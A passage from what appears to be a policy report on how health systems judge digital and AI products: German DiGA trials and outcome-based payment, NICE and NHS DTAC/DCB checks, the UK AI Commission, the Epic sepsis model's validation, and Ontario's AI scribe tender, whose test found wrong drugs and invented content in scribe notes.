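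Provisional listing can also mislead patients. GKV-Spitzenverband reports that some manufacturers advertise "clinically confirmed" effectiveness while their trials are still under way. It wants parliament to abolish provisional listing and apply negotiated prices from the first day. AOK-Bundesverband, the association of AOK insurers, made similar demands in *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (August 2026). It also called for patients to have a compulsory test period of at least 14 days and to contribute towards the cost.

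German lawmakers deliberately set a low standard of evidence for digital health applications (DiGA). *Proof of the benefit of digital health applications of a "sobering" quality* (2025), an article in the independent drug bulletin arznei-telegramm, explains that they considered the apps low-risk and expected them to cost comparatively little, so they thought demanding the kind of proof required of new drugs would be disproportionate. For a new drug, a joint committee of doctors, hospitals and insurers chooses the treatment to compare it with, and the price reflects how much better the drug is. A DiGA manufacturer chooses its own comparison and outcome, and a bigger benefit does not bring a higher price. The argument from cost is weaker now that the average opening price has risen from €411 to €544, although the €170 million a year spent on DiGA is still well under 0.1% of what Germany's statutory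 insurers spend.

### How good are the trials?

Sippli and colleagues examined 23 approval studies for 21 permanently listed apps. Another 12 apps were permanently listed by March 2024 but had no published study yet, because the rules give manufacturers a year to publish. All 23 studies were randomised trials, which is more than the law requires. They had between 56 and 1,245 participants, with an average of 321, and 13 dealt with mental health. The typical app was a self-guided online course based on cognitive behavioural therapy. In 21 of the studies, the comparison group continued with its usual care, and in most it received the app after a wait.

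Every study found a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome, partly because an app whose trial failed would not have won a permanent listing. The failed trials are not public. Many of the reported benefits were large. Researchers often express a benefit as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The results ranged from 0.34, on one measure of drinking in a trial of an alcohol app, to 1.79 in the smallest trial, which tested an insomnia app with 56 people.

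Sippli and colleagues assessed the studies with RoB 2, a standard tool for judging whether the way researchers ran a trial could have distorted its result. They rated all 23 at high risk of bias. The most common problem, in 21 studies, was how the researchers measured the outcome. A patient who has used a depression app for three months knows they were treated and hopes it worked. When they rate their own mood on a questionnaire, that hope may account for some of the improvement.

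The second problem, in 15 studies, was missing data. On average, 21.7% of participants in the app groups dropped out before the main measurement, compared with 11.8% in the comparison groups. This difference can exaggerate an app's benefit. If two groups each start with 100 people, 22 might leave the app group because the app isn't helping them, and 39 of the remaining 78 might improve, which is 50%. In the other group, 12 might leave and 35 of the remaining 88 improve, which is 40%. The app appears to lead by ten percentage points, but if nobody who left improved, the true figures would be 39% and 35%, a lead of four points. Statisticians can allow for missing data, but many of the published studies did not do so adequately. In the trial of a stop-smoking app, more than half of the app group had dropped out by three months.

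Other reviews agree. *PD19 Next Generation Methods* (Kolominsky-Rabas and Dietzel, 2025) found a high risk of bias in the trials of all six apps it assessed, mainly because participants knew which group they were in. *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)* (Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues, 2026) found the same complaints across the published literature, along with small samples and comparison groups that received no new treatment. Sippli and colleagues saw no sign that newer trials were better than older ones.

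The manufacturers have a serious reply. A drug trial can hide who is getting the treatment by giving the other group a dummy pill, but Meskendahl and Bachmann argue that a dummy app rarely works. If it is too simple, patients will realise it is a dummy, and if it contains plausible exercises, those may themselves help. Also, only the patient can report pain or low mood. Nearly every trial of psychotherapy would fail by this standard too. Sippli and colleagues partly concede the point, and question whether the tool should always count patients' own reports as a source of bias.

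But a manufacturer can compare its app with something other than a dummy app or a waiting list. The trial of Vivira, a back-pain app, compared it with standard physiotherapy. In a trial of Selfapy's depression course, the comparison group received weekly mindfulness exercises by email, though 47% of that group dropped out. A trial can also measure outcomes that don't depend on the patient's opinion. In the trial of Oviva Direkt, an app for obesity, study staff weighed the participants and found that app users had lost 2.9 kg more than the others. It was the only one of the 22 conventional trials that Sippli and colleagues rated at low risk of bias in measurement.

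Meskendahl and Bachmann also say that published articles contain only a fraction of what BfArM sees. The regulator requires an analysis that includes people who dropped out and makes cautious assumptions about them, and study reports often exceed 100 pages. If they are right, the evidence may be better than the reviews suggest. But BfArM does not publish its assessments, so doctors and outside researchers cannot check this. Publishing the full reports would settle much of this argument at little cost.

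BfArM's president, Karl Broich, takes a position between the two sides. In a foreword to the manufacturers' report, he welcomes the randomised trials, cites the review by Sippli and colleagues, and accepts that "evidence quality, comparability, and long-term follow-up must be further developed". Eight of the 23 studies had no follow-up after the main measurement, though many of the conditions are chronic.

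arznei-telegramm points out that none of the trials compares DiGAs for the same condition with each other, so a doctor choosing between several depression apps has no direct evidence on which is best. It also warns that people who join a trial online are likely to be more comfortable with technology than the average patient. The evidence supports the claim that people given these apps tend to report feeling better than people left waiting for one. It is much weaker on how large the benefit is and how long it lasts.

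### Paying by results from 2026

Since 1 January 2026, German law has required at least 20% of the payment for each DiGA to depend on its performance after listing. Insurers and manufacturers must renegotiate older agreements that lack such a component. At the average negotiated price of €227, the 20% minimum would be about €45 per prescription.

An ordinance that took effect on 1 February sets out what manufacturers of permanently listed apps must measure. Covington (2026), a law firm, summarises the requirements:

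- how long and how often patients use the app each week, and how many stop
- how satisfied patients are, from a standard questionnaire
- how patients rate their own health, also from a standard questionnaire

Patients can decline to answer the questionnaires. Manufacturers began collecting the data in the third quarter of 2026 and must send the first set to BfArM by 15 April 2027. BfArM will check that the figures are plausible and publish them once an app has usage data from at least 200 people in a quarter. Manufacturers seeking permanent listing must now also record use of the app during their trials. If an app contains AI covered by the EU's AI Act, the listing application must include information on compliance with the Act.

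Insurers and manufacturers both dislike the scheme. In a joint statement, GKV-Spitzenverband and the manufacturers' associations called it a source of considerable bureaucracy. They objected that they could already agree on performance-based prices voluntarily, and that the payment rule applies more than a year before the first data are due. In December 2025, manufacturers' groups also complained in vfa's *Vier Jahre DiGA-Rahmenvereinbarung* (2025) that growing demands for evidence were slowing innovation.

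A weightier objection is that the new measurements, unlike the approval trials, have no comparison group. Many people with depression or back pain improve over three months anyway, so an app could score well without having helped. Minutes of use are an even poorer guide, since patients who recover may stop early while those who are still ill continue. Linking payment to use could also encourage manufacturers to make their apps harder to put down. The figures will still be useful for spotting an app that hardly anyone opens after the first week, which a trial with motivated volunteers might miss.

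The rules for DiGAs may change again. The health ministry's draft law on health data and digital innovation would amend the section of the social code that governs them, according to the table of contents of a response by GKV-Spitzenverband (2026). Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesundheitsfachleute fordern praxistaugliche Digitalisierung* (2026) reports that experts were commenting on the government's bill in parliament in October 2026.

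### England asks for evidence in proportion to risk

Meskendahl and Bachmann report that regional NHS bodies in England pay for digital therapies from their own budgets, drawing on evaluations by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and that a nationally funded route is planned from 2026. England has had no equivalent of the German list, which requires every statutory insurer to pay for the therapies on it.

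NICE's Evidence Standards Framework, which dates from 2018 and had a major update in 2022, sets out for companies and NHS buyers how much evidence a digital product should have. It sorts products into three tiers by what they do. Tier A covers software that helps the health service run, such as an appointment system. Tier B covers products that help people understand or look after their health, such as a symptom diary. Tier C covers products that diagnose or treat disease or guide decisions about care. All three tiers have to meet standards on matters such as design and value, but the most demanding standard on clinical effectiveness applies only to tier C. A depression course that would be a DiGA in Germany falls into tier C, so its maker should have a good study showing that it works in a setting relevant to British care.

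This saves small companies from running a clinical trial of an appointment system. It also gives a buyer a reason to refuse when the maker of a treatment app offers only testimonials and download figures. The weakness is that the framework sorts products by function, and a product with a modest purpose can still do harm. An AI scribe sold only to save typing looks like tier A software, yet a wrong dose in its note could injure a patient. The framework is guidance about evidence, not a licence, so a buyer still needs separate checks on matters such as data protection, which the NHS covers in its DTAC form.

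The 2022 update directly addressed AI, including software whose algorithms change over time. Under the update, the company should agree with the evaluator on how to measure use and track changes in performance after deployment. NICE can also recommend a promising product for use while the company gathers the missing evidence. This resembles provisional listing, but it does not oblige every part of the NHS to pay the company's chosen price.

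### Authorised but unpaid in the United States

In the United States, a "prescription digital therapeutic" is an app that patients can get only through a clinician. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it as a medical device. If the FDA is satisfied, the company may market the app, but no insurer has to pay for it. Each private insurer and each state's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes, decides whether to cover it.

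Pear Therapeutics, a Boston company, was the best-known test of this route. In 2017 the FDA authorised its app reSET, a 12-week course for people with addictions, to be used alongside ordinary outpatient treatment. The FDA relied on a trial of 399 patients, in which 40.3% of those who used the program stayed abstinent, compared with 17.6% of those who had only standard treatment. As in the German trials, participants knew which group they were in. Those given the program used an earlier desktop version rather than the phone app. The FDA later authorised two more Pear products, for opioid addiction and chronic insomnia.

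Pear went public in December 2021 at a valuation of about $1.6 billion. Doctors then wrote tens of thousands of prescriptions, but many patients never started the treatment, and insurers often refused to pay for those who did. The company's revenue in 2022 was under $13 million. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 and sold its assets for about $6 million. Its chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed insurers for refusing to pay for treatments that worked. Insurers could reasonably have wanted more evidence that the apps worked outside trials and saved money. Pear had also spent heavily in the hope that insurers would pay.

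Since then, payment for digital therapies in the United States has improved in some respects. Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, introduced billing codes for some digital mental health treatments in 2025. Meskendahl and Bachmann still describe the American system as fragmented.

Pear's failure shows that a regulator's approval has little commercial value when nobody has agreed in advance what evidence will trigger payment. German manufacturers know what they have to prove and that every statutory insurer will pay once they have proved it, but nine of them still became insolvent.

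### What a buyer of AI can borrow

A school district buying an AI tutor can copy the German requirement to name an outcome before the trial begins. The outcome should matter to pupils and be hard for the vendor to influence. For example, the district could choose marks on an algebra test that pupils sit without the tutor, rather than hours spent using it. Districts would also benefit from choosing the same test. Three of the German trials each used a different questionnaire to measure quality of life, which makes their results hard to compare.

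The district also needs a comparison group, and it can often get one cheaply because few districts introduce a product everywhere at once. It could draw lots to decide which classes start in September and which in January, then test all of them in December. Teachers who don't know which classes had the tutor should mark the papers. The result would then not depend on how pupils feel about the product, which was the main weakness of the German trials. A health service could do the same with a chatbot that supports patients with diabetes, using blood tests instead of a questionnaire. The effort should depend on the risk, as in NICE's tiers. American education law has its own ranking of evidence for school programmes.

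A deadline for evidence works best if the contract ends automatically when the vendor misses it. Under the German rules, someone has to remove the app, and sinCephalea's manufacturer delayed its app's removal in court for over a year. If the contract expires instead, the vendor has to persuade the buyer to continue.

Part of the payment should depend on results. German insurers pay first and try to recover the money later, which fails when the manufacturer is insolvent. A district with a $100,000 contract could instead pay $70,000 during the year and hold back $30,000 until the December results are in. A small vendor may not survive the year if the district holds back too much, and the district will have trouble defending a deduction if it never agreed with the vendor what counted as success.

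The German model works badly for products that keep changing. The oldest approval trial that Sippli and colleagues reviewed began in 2012, eight years before Germany listed its first DiGA. That delay is tolerable for a fixed course of written exercises, which can stay much the same for a decade. But if an AI tutor's model changes several times in a school year, a 12-month trial would measure a mixture of versions, and none of them might still be on sale when the results came out.

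German officials have faced a mild form of this problem. Manufacturers must notify BfArM of significant changes to a listed app, and the federal cybersecurity office has said it will take up the manufacturers' proposal to certify a company's process for releasing updates instead of every update. That approach suits security fixes better than a new AI model, which could change every answer that a pupil or patient receives. A buyer can use a trial to find out whether this kind of tutoring helps pupils learn algebra, and the finding should hold for a while if the lessons and the way pupils use them stay the same. The buyer can use the repeated acceptance test to check whether the current version gives safe and correct answers.

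Trials of this size are also poor at finding rare harms. The average German study had about 160 people using the app. If an AI chatbot gave dangerous advice to one user in 1,000, a study with 160 users would have about a 15% chance of including any such case. A product can therefore pass a properly run trial of its benefits and still be unsafe. If 50,000 pupils in a school district used it, the same rate would mean that about 50 of them received dangerous advice.

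## How do health services check AI products before buying them?

Hospitals can seldom run a clinical trial before they buy an AI product, so they rely on checks done by others and on documents from the seller. England has several layers of national checks, each dealing with a different risk. The United States leaves more to individual hospitals, and some do far more than others.

### The layers of checks in England

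An NHS trust might want to buy software that examines chest X-rays and moves those showing suspected cancer to the front of the radiologists' queue. Software that helps to diagnose a disease is a medical device, so its manufacturer must register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) before selling it in Britain. Registration does not mean that the MHRA has tested the product.

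The amount of independent checking a product has had depends on its risk class. For Class I, the lowest, the manufacturer usually declares for itself that the product meets the rules. For higher classes, an independent organisation called an approved body audits the manufacturer and reviews its clinical evidence, including any studies of how accurately the software reads X-rays. The trust should therefore ask which class the product is in, and what its intended purpose is, before relying on the registration.

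Next the trust asks the manufacturer to complete the DTAC form, the baseline check for digital health products, and attach supporting documents. NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* covers five areas: clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability and accessibility. The trust's own specialists then review the form and documents. For example, a clinical safety officer reads the clinical safety part and a data protection specialist reads the data protection part. A senior person is accountable for each part.

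Since 6 April 2026 trusts have had to use a new version of the form with 25% fewer questions. NHS England removed questions that suppliers already answer elsewhere, such as in the Data Security and Protection Toolkit and a questionnaire for medical devices. The shorter form saves work, and trusts lose no information if they also read those other documents. But NHS England did relax the standard by no longer requiring the clinical safety officer named on the form to have taken NHS England's own training course.

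Some of DTAC's rules suit AI well. The manufacturer must keep a form for each version of the product, and the trust should record which version it assessed and reassess anything an upgrade changes. A free trial needs the same assessment as a purchase, so a supplier can't avoid DTAC by giving its software away, as edtech companies often do in schools. But DTAC does not cover software sold for general purposes, such as a finance system, so it might not cover a general-purpose chatbot, even if doctors used the chatbot to summarise patients' histories.

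The five areas do not include accuracy. Trusts are not allowed to rewrite the form, but they can send the manufacturer extra questions about anything it leaves out. A trust buying the X-ray software could ask how many cancers the software missed at each hospital that has tested it, and what kind of X-ray machine each hospital used. NICE's evidence framework can help the trust judge whether the answers are good enough.

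Two trusts considering the same product may each have to review the same form. techUK, which represents technology companies, wants the NHS to assess each product once and let other buyers reuse the result. NHS England is considering a central store of completed forms and a certification scheme, but it does not currently endorse DTAC certificates from outside companies. Even when one NHS body buys on behalf of several, each of the others is still responsible for making sure the product meets the requirements.

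### Two safety standards and a hazard log

The clinical safety part of DTAC depends on a standard called DCB0129, which sets out how manufacturers of health IT systems should manage risks to patients. A companion standard, DCB0160, applies to the organisation that puts the system into use. Under both, a qualified clinician acts as clinical safety officer and oversees a hazard log, which lists ways the product could contribute to harm, with a rating for each and the steps taken to reduce it. The manufacturer and the trust each then use the log to argue, in a written safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

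Each side needs its own log because each knows different things. The manufacturer knows what images it used to train the software. The trust knows that its emergency department takes many X-rays on portable machines, and that the radiologists are three weeks behind. An invented entry in the trust's log might look like this:

| Part of the entry | What the trust writes |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software gives a low priority to an X-ray that shows a cancer |
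| Possible cause | The image came from a portable machine, and the training images did not |
| Possible harm | A radiologist reads the image weeks late and treatment is delayed |
| Initial risk | Considerable severity, medium likelihood: 3 out of 5 |
| Manufacturer's control | The software refuses to rank images from portable machines |
| Trust's control | A radiologist reads every X-ray within seven days, whatever its priority |
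| Evidence | A test with 100 portable images, and a weekly count of unread X-rays |
| Remaining risk | Considerable severity, low likelihood: 2 out of 5 |

The evidence row deserves the closest reading. Without evidence, the likelihood falls from medium to low only because somebody chose to lower it, and that person may be under pressure to get the software running quickly. Neither standard sets a minimum accuracy for an AI product. A trust could list "staff training" as its only control and still produce a log that looks complete.

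The steps differ in how much anyone tests the product:

| Step | Who does the work | Does anyone test the product? |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA registration | Manufacturer | No |
| Class I declaration | Manufacturer | Only the manufacturer |
| Review for higher classes | Approved body | It mainly reviews the manufacturer's own tests |
| DTAC | Manufacturer completes the form, trust reviews it | The trust reads documents, which may include results of security tests |
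| DCB0129 | Manufacturer | Only where the manufacturer tests a safety control |
| DCB0160 | Trust | Only where the trust tests a safety control |

A product could pass all of these steps without anyone testing it on the trust's own patients. NHS England also warns that a product can meet DTAC and still be a poor fit for a particular organisation. The paperwork is still useful because it can reveal that a supplier has never considered portable X-ray machines. NHS England is now reviewing both DCB standards.

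### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, and over the following year the Commission heard from more than 12,000 people. It published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its central criticism was that current rules suit products that stay the same, but an AI product may change after approval and may work better in one hospital than another.

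The best-known proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the MHRA would give it a fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in practice. Germany's provisional listing also lets patients use a product before the evidence is complete, but any doctor there can prescribe the app. Under the Commission's plan, suitable places to start would be healthcare providers that can show they are ready to manage the risks, according to HTN's trade press report *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Later buyers could be misled if a salesperson presents an early-stage authorisation as a full one.

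The Commission also wants monitoring to continue for as long as a device is in use. Manufacturers would report more regularly on how their devices perform and have a clear way to tell the regulator when performance declines. The public would have access to a device's safety record, including adverse incidents. Manufacturers that break the law could face fines.

The most useful recommendation for buyers is that contracts should set out the risk controls that the manufacturer and the healthcare provider each promise to maintain. In the X-ray example, the manufacturer might promise to give 30 days' notice of a new model, and the trust might promise to have a radiologist read every image within seven days. The Commission recommends this so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". At an early meeting, members also called unclear liability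 a significant obstacle to adopting AI, according to the National AI Commission minutes.

The Commission also recommends an AI readiness toolbox to help hospitals judge whether they can use a particular product safely. Hospitals would share their risk controls and in return could consult a collection of other hospitals' methods. An NHS project has already produced something similar, a checklist described in the NHS's *Shaping safer AI adoption*. A provider uses it to identify the harms a specific tool could cause, note which controls it already has, and add any that are missing. The checklist is close to what DCB0160 asks for, so the health department will need to combine the two if it wants to avoid giving safety officers another form.

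The Commission said that many AI products are in Class I solely because their manufacturers declared them so, which leaves little understanding of their risks and benefits, and that some may need outside scrutiny before hospitals use them. HTN also notes recent MHRA guidance that some AI scribes are not medical devices, so the buyer's own checks matter even more for those products.

Health services need staff to carry out all of these checks. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, the charity that supported the Commission's research, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely. A specialist hospital with its own data scientists could use the toolbox immediately, but a small trust with one clinical safety officer might struggle to keep its hazard logs up to date. *Reflections on the National Commission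 into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, adds that having a person in charge is weak protection when the software's output has in practice already settled the decision. For example, a radiologist may look less carefully at an X-ray ranked 400th in a queue.

On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations, as the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records. Acceptance did not itself change any rule. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the first steps:

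- draft MHRA guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers may change an AI device after approval
- a consultation in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and in which class
- a full timetable, with responsibilities, by spring 2027

The MHRA is also starting a third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers and hospitals on problems that current rules handle badly. According to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026), this phase will test ways of monitoring AI devices once hospitals are using them. Until new rules arrive, a trust that wants notice of model changes or regular performance figures has to ask for them in its contract.

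### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case for local testing comes from the United States. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records software, offered its customers a model that repeatedly estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors want to catch early. The model worked inside records software that hospitals already had, and hundreds of them adopted it though the FDA had not reviewed it.

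Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, its sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it caught) was 33%, so it missed 1,709 cases. It would still have raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

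Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Lowering the score that triggers an alert would have caught more cases and caused more false alarms, but it could not have raised the AUC of 0.63, because AUC doesn't depend on that threshold.

Part of the trouble was that the early version of the model used doctors' orders, including orders for antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, counted only the scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a common test for suspected serious infection. On those scores, the model did little better than chance. A model can therefore score well in an evaluation by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis, without helping patients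 nobody is worried about yet.

Epic released a new version in 2022 that relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis. Epic also advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 results describe the old version, so they are not a reason to reject the current one. But a hospital that follows Epic's advice will be using a version that no other hospital has tested, so it has even more reason to run its own test.

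### Why an average can mislead a buyer

An accurate average can hide poor results at individual hospitals. Suppose a vendor tests a sepsis model at two hospitals. It catches 720 of 900 cases (80%) at the large one and 30 of 100 (30%) at the small one. The vendor can truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 75% across both, but a buyer that resembles the small hospital would get a model that misses 70% of cases.

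A 2023 study of Epic's original model found that its accuracy also varied among real hospitals, even though all nine belonged to the same American network. Patients differ between hospitals in age and in how ill they are. Staff also differ in how soon they order blood tests and enter the results in the records, which are the model's only source of information about a patient.

The usefulness of an alert also depends on how common the disease is. At Michigan, where sepsis occurred in about 7% of hospital stays, roughly one alert in eight was right. Suppose the model has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate at another hospital, where only 2% of patients develop sepsis. Among 10,000 patients, 200 would have sepsis and the model would catch 66 of them. It would also flag about 1,670 of the 9,800 patients without sepsis. Only about one alert in 26 would be right, and nurses would soon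 learn to ignore the alerts.

### What American hospitals have to check, and what they do check

From January 2025, a federal rule required vendors of certified records software to give hospitals 31 items of information about each predictive model they supplied, including its intended use, its training data, how the developer had checked it for fairness, and how well it performed. Congress had tied payments for electronic records to the same certification programme in 2009. The rule set no minimum standard that models had to meet. If nobody outside the company had validated a model, the vendor could mark that item as unavailable and keep its certificate.

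In December 2025 the federal health department proposed dropping this requirement as part of a wider cut to its certification rules. A hospital can protect itself against repeal by putting the same list in its contracts. The contracts would also bind vendors that don't sell certified records software, whom the federal rule did not cover directly.

Hospitals also have voluntary guidance on using AI, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a law firm summary by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, lists the guidance's subjects, which include governance, data security, reporting of safety events, and assessment of risk and bias. A hospital can ignore all of the guidance and keep its accreditation.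 The Joint Commission is developing a voluntary AI certification, and the Coalition has written detailed playbooks to go with it. HIT Consultant, a trade publication, reports that the playbooks are meant for small community clinics as well as large academic hospitals.

For buyers who want something closer to a tender document, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) includes about 15 pages of questions for AI vendors, sample contract wording, and an appendix on verifying and validating products with their suppliers. The council is an industry coalition that advises the government on protecting health services.

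*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. It found that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their records software. Among hospitals using models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had done so for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances and those belonging to larger systems were more likely to have evaluated their models.

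A federal analysis of the following year's survey found higher shares, about four-fifths for accuracy and three-quarters for bias. Both sets of figures rely on hospitals' own accounts of their work, so they cannot show whether a hospital ran a careful study or only looked at a vendor's dashboard. The gap between rich and poor hospitals is more troubling than the averages, because a hospital with less money may treat patients unlike those in the vendor's data and is also less likely to find out if the model works badly for them.

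### Testing a product on the hospital's own patients

A hospital can test many AI products without putting any patient at risk. The trust buying X-ray software could start by running it on last year's images, since it already knows which of those patients turned out to have cancer. It could then run the software in the background on new images for a month or two, hiding the results from the radiologists. This second test would show whether the software works with the trust's current machines and computer systems, and it could serve as the acceptance test.

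The test has to include enough people with the disease. If the software finds 40 of 50 cancers, its sensitivity in the test is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. If it finds 160 of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. A small hospital may need several years of old images to collect 200 cancers. Checking for bias requires even more cases. If only 20 of the 200 patients belong to a particular ethnic group, the result for that group will be very imprecise.

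Because staff don't see the software's results during a background test, it cannot show how they will behave once they do. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*, another law firm's guide, warns that AI models make errors at meaningful rates and that clinicians who have come to rely on them often miss those errors. The trust could follow its background test with a short supervised period in which a second radiologist reads a sample of the low-priority images without seeing the software's ranking. If the second reader keeps finding cancers that the first reader missed, the trust will have found a problem that testing the software alone would not have revealed.

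If the trust keeps the test images secret from the manufacturer, it can reuse them after a model update and compare the old and new versions case by case. An update that finds five more cancers overall may still miss three that the old version caught, and the radiologists will want to review those three before the trust accepts the update.

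## What happened when health services bought AI scribes?

AI scribes draft notes of consultations, and doctors should check each note before it enters the patient's record. Few family practices can test this software themselves, so Ontario and England each created a central list of suppliers. Ontario tested the scribes and found errors in notes from all 20 of the vendors it later approved. England left the testing to local buyers.

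### How Ontario built its list

Since 27 April 2025, clinics and hospitals in Ontario have been able to buy AI scribes from a list of approved vendors under *Tender-20123* from Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency. The vendor of record arrangement lasts three years, with an optional fourth. The Ministry of Health started the scribe programme and paid part of its cost. Use of the list is voluntary, and doctors may buy a scribe that isn't on it.

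There was good reason to have the list. In September 2024, before it existed, an unapproved transcription tool that a former staff member had used at an Ontario hospital recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario chose the vendors. In the first stage, vendors attested that their products met mandatory requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators scored each bid out of 530 points, and a vendor needed 371 to get onto the list.

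| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total (rounded) | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| Security, including outside audits | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Note formats, languages and multiple speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
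| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A vendor could earn almost eight times as many points for its headquarters, ownership, partners and experience in Ontario as for writing accurate notes, and more than twice as many for accepting Supply Ontario's contract without changes.

The only pass mark in this stage applied to the total. Spence points out that a vendor could therefore score zero on accuracy, security and bias and still be approved. A few invented bids show how far this goes:

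| Bid | Points | As a percentage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, except for zero on accuracy | 510 | 96% | Approved |
| Perfect, except for zero on accuracy, security and bias | 407 | 77% | Approved |
| Perfect, but with no presence in Ontario | 371 | 70% | Approved, with nothing to spare |
| No presence in Ontario, and one point lost elsewhere | 370 | Just under 70% | Rejected |

The last two rows matter because real bids don't earn full marks. The average approved vendor earned 269 of the 371 points unrelated to location. A company from outside the province with an equally good product would have missed the pass mark by 102 points.

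Spence recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias, and setting a minimum score for each. The minimum scores would make more difference, because with a pass mark of 70%, a vendor can score zero on any criterion worth 30% or less and still pass if it does well enough on the others. Even if Supply Ontario had raised accuracy from 4% to 20% of the total, a vendor could have passed with a zero for accuracy. A minimum of 14 out of 20 for accuracy would have prevented that. It would also have excluded at least one of the approved vendors, and probably several, since they averaged 12.

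### Errors in the simulated consultations

The 20 points for accuracy depended on a single exercise. Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. Each vendor ran them through its scribe and sent back the notes. Medical professionals then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. The reviewers came from OntarioMD, which helps doctors use digital tools, and Ontario Health, the provincial health agency.

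Their comments on the 20 vendors that Supply Ontario approved included these findings:

- 12 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- 9 invented content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned.
- 17 missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one recording, and 6 did so in both.

One invented statement was "no masses found", although the people in the recording had not discussed masses. A doctor reading that note later might think a colleague had examined the patient for lumps and found none.

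Two recordings are too few to estimate how often a scribe makes mistakes. The figures count products that made an error, so they don't mean that 60% of notes from Ontario's scribes name the wrong drug. But the test was easy to cheat in. Vendors worked offline and could have processed the recordings several times and sent the best result. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, and Supply Ontario did not ask for a live demonstration. The scribes may do worse in a busy clinic than they did in the test.

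### Missing documents

Eleven of the 20 approved vendors had not submitted any of the outside security reports or certificates that Supply Ontario accepted. Five had not submitted a threat risk assessment, which looks for weaknesses in a system's security, or a privacy impact assessment, which looks for risks to patients' personal information. The tender let vendors give a date for supplying security documents instead of submitting them, and all 20 declared that they had what was needed. Spence gives totals without naming the vendors, so a clinic can't tell from the audit which scribes lacked the documents.

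Supply Ontario's public page says the agency required vendors to provide at least one recognised security certification, so a clinic that relied on the page might not suspect a problem. If a vendor submitted an audit report, evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and whether the auditor had noted exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks of AI. They accepted the vendors' word that patient data stayed in Canada. Vendors only had to describe their processes for addressing bias, so a vendor could get points without testing its scribe on people with different accents.

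Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario doctors who use AI scribes, think this reliance on vendors' own statements matters more than the invented content that made headlines. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, they recall that officials assured doctors that approved scribes met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage". They also cite a finding by the Investigative Journalism Foundation that one approved vendor had published testimonials from doctors who did not exist.

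### How Supply Ontario replied

Supply Ontario refused to give more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. But vendors passed the mandatory stage by attesting to their own compliance, and some of them then submitted notes that named the wrong drug. Supply Ontario's argument would have been reasonable if someone had checked the mandatory requirements, because a pass/fail condition can matter more than any number of points.

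The agency did agree to set minimum thresholds when it buys AI in future. It said it would do this to emphasise security and privacy, and did not mention accuracy. Its other replies vary in firmness:

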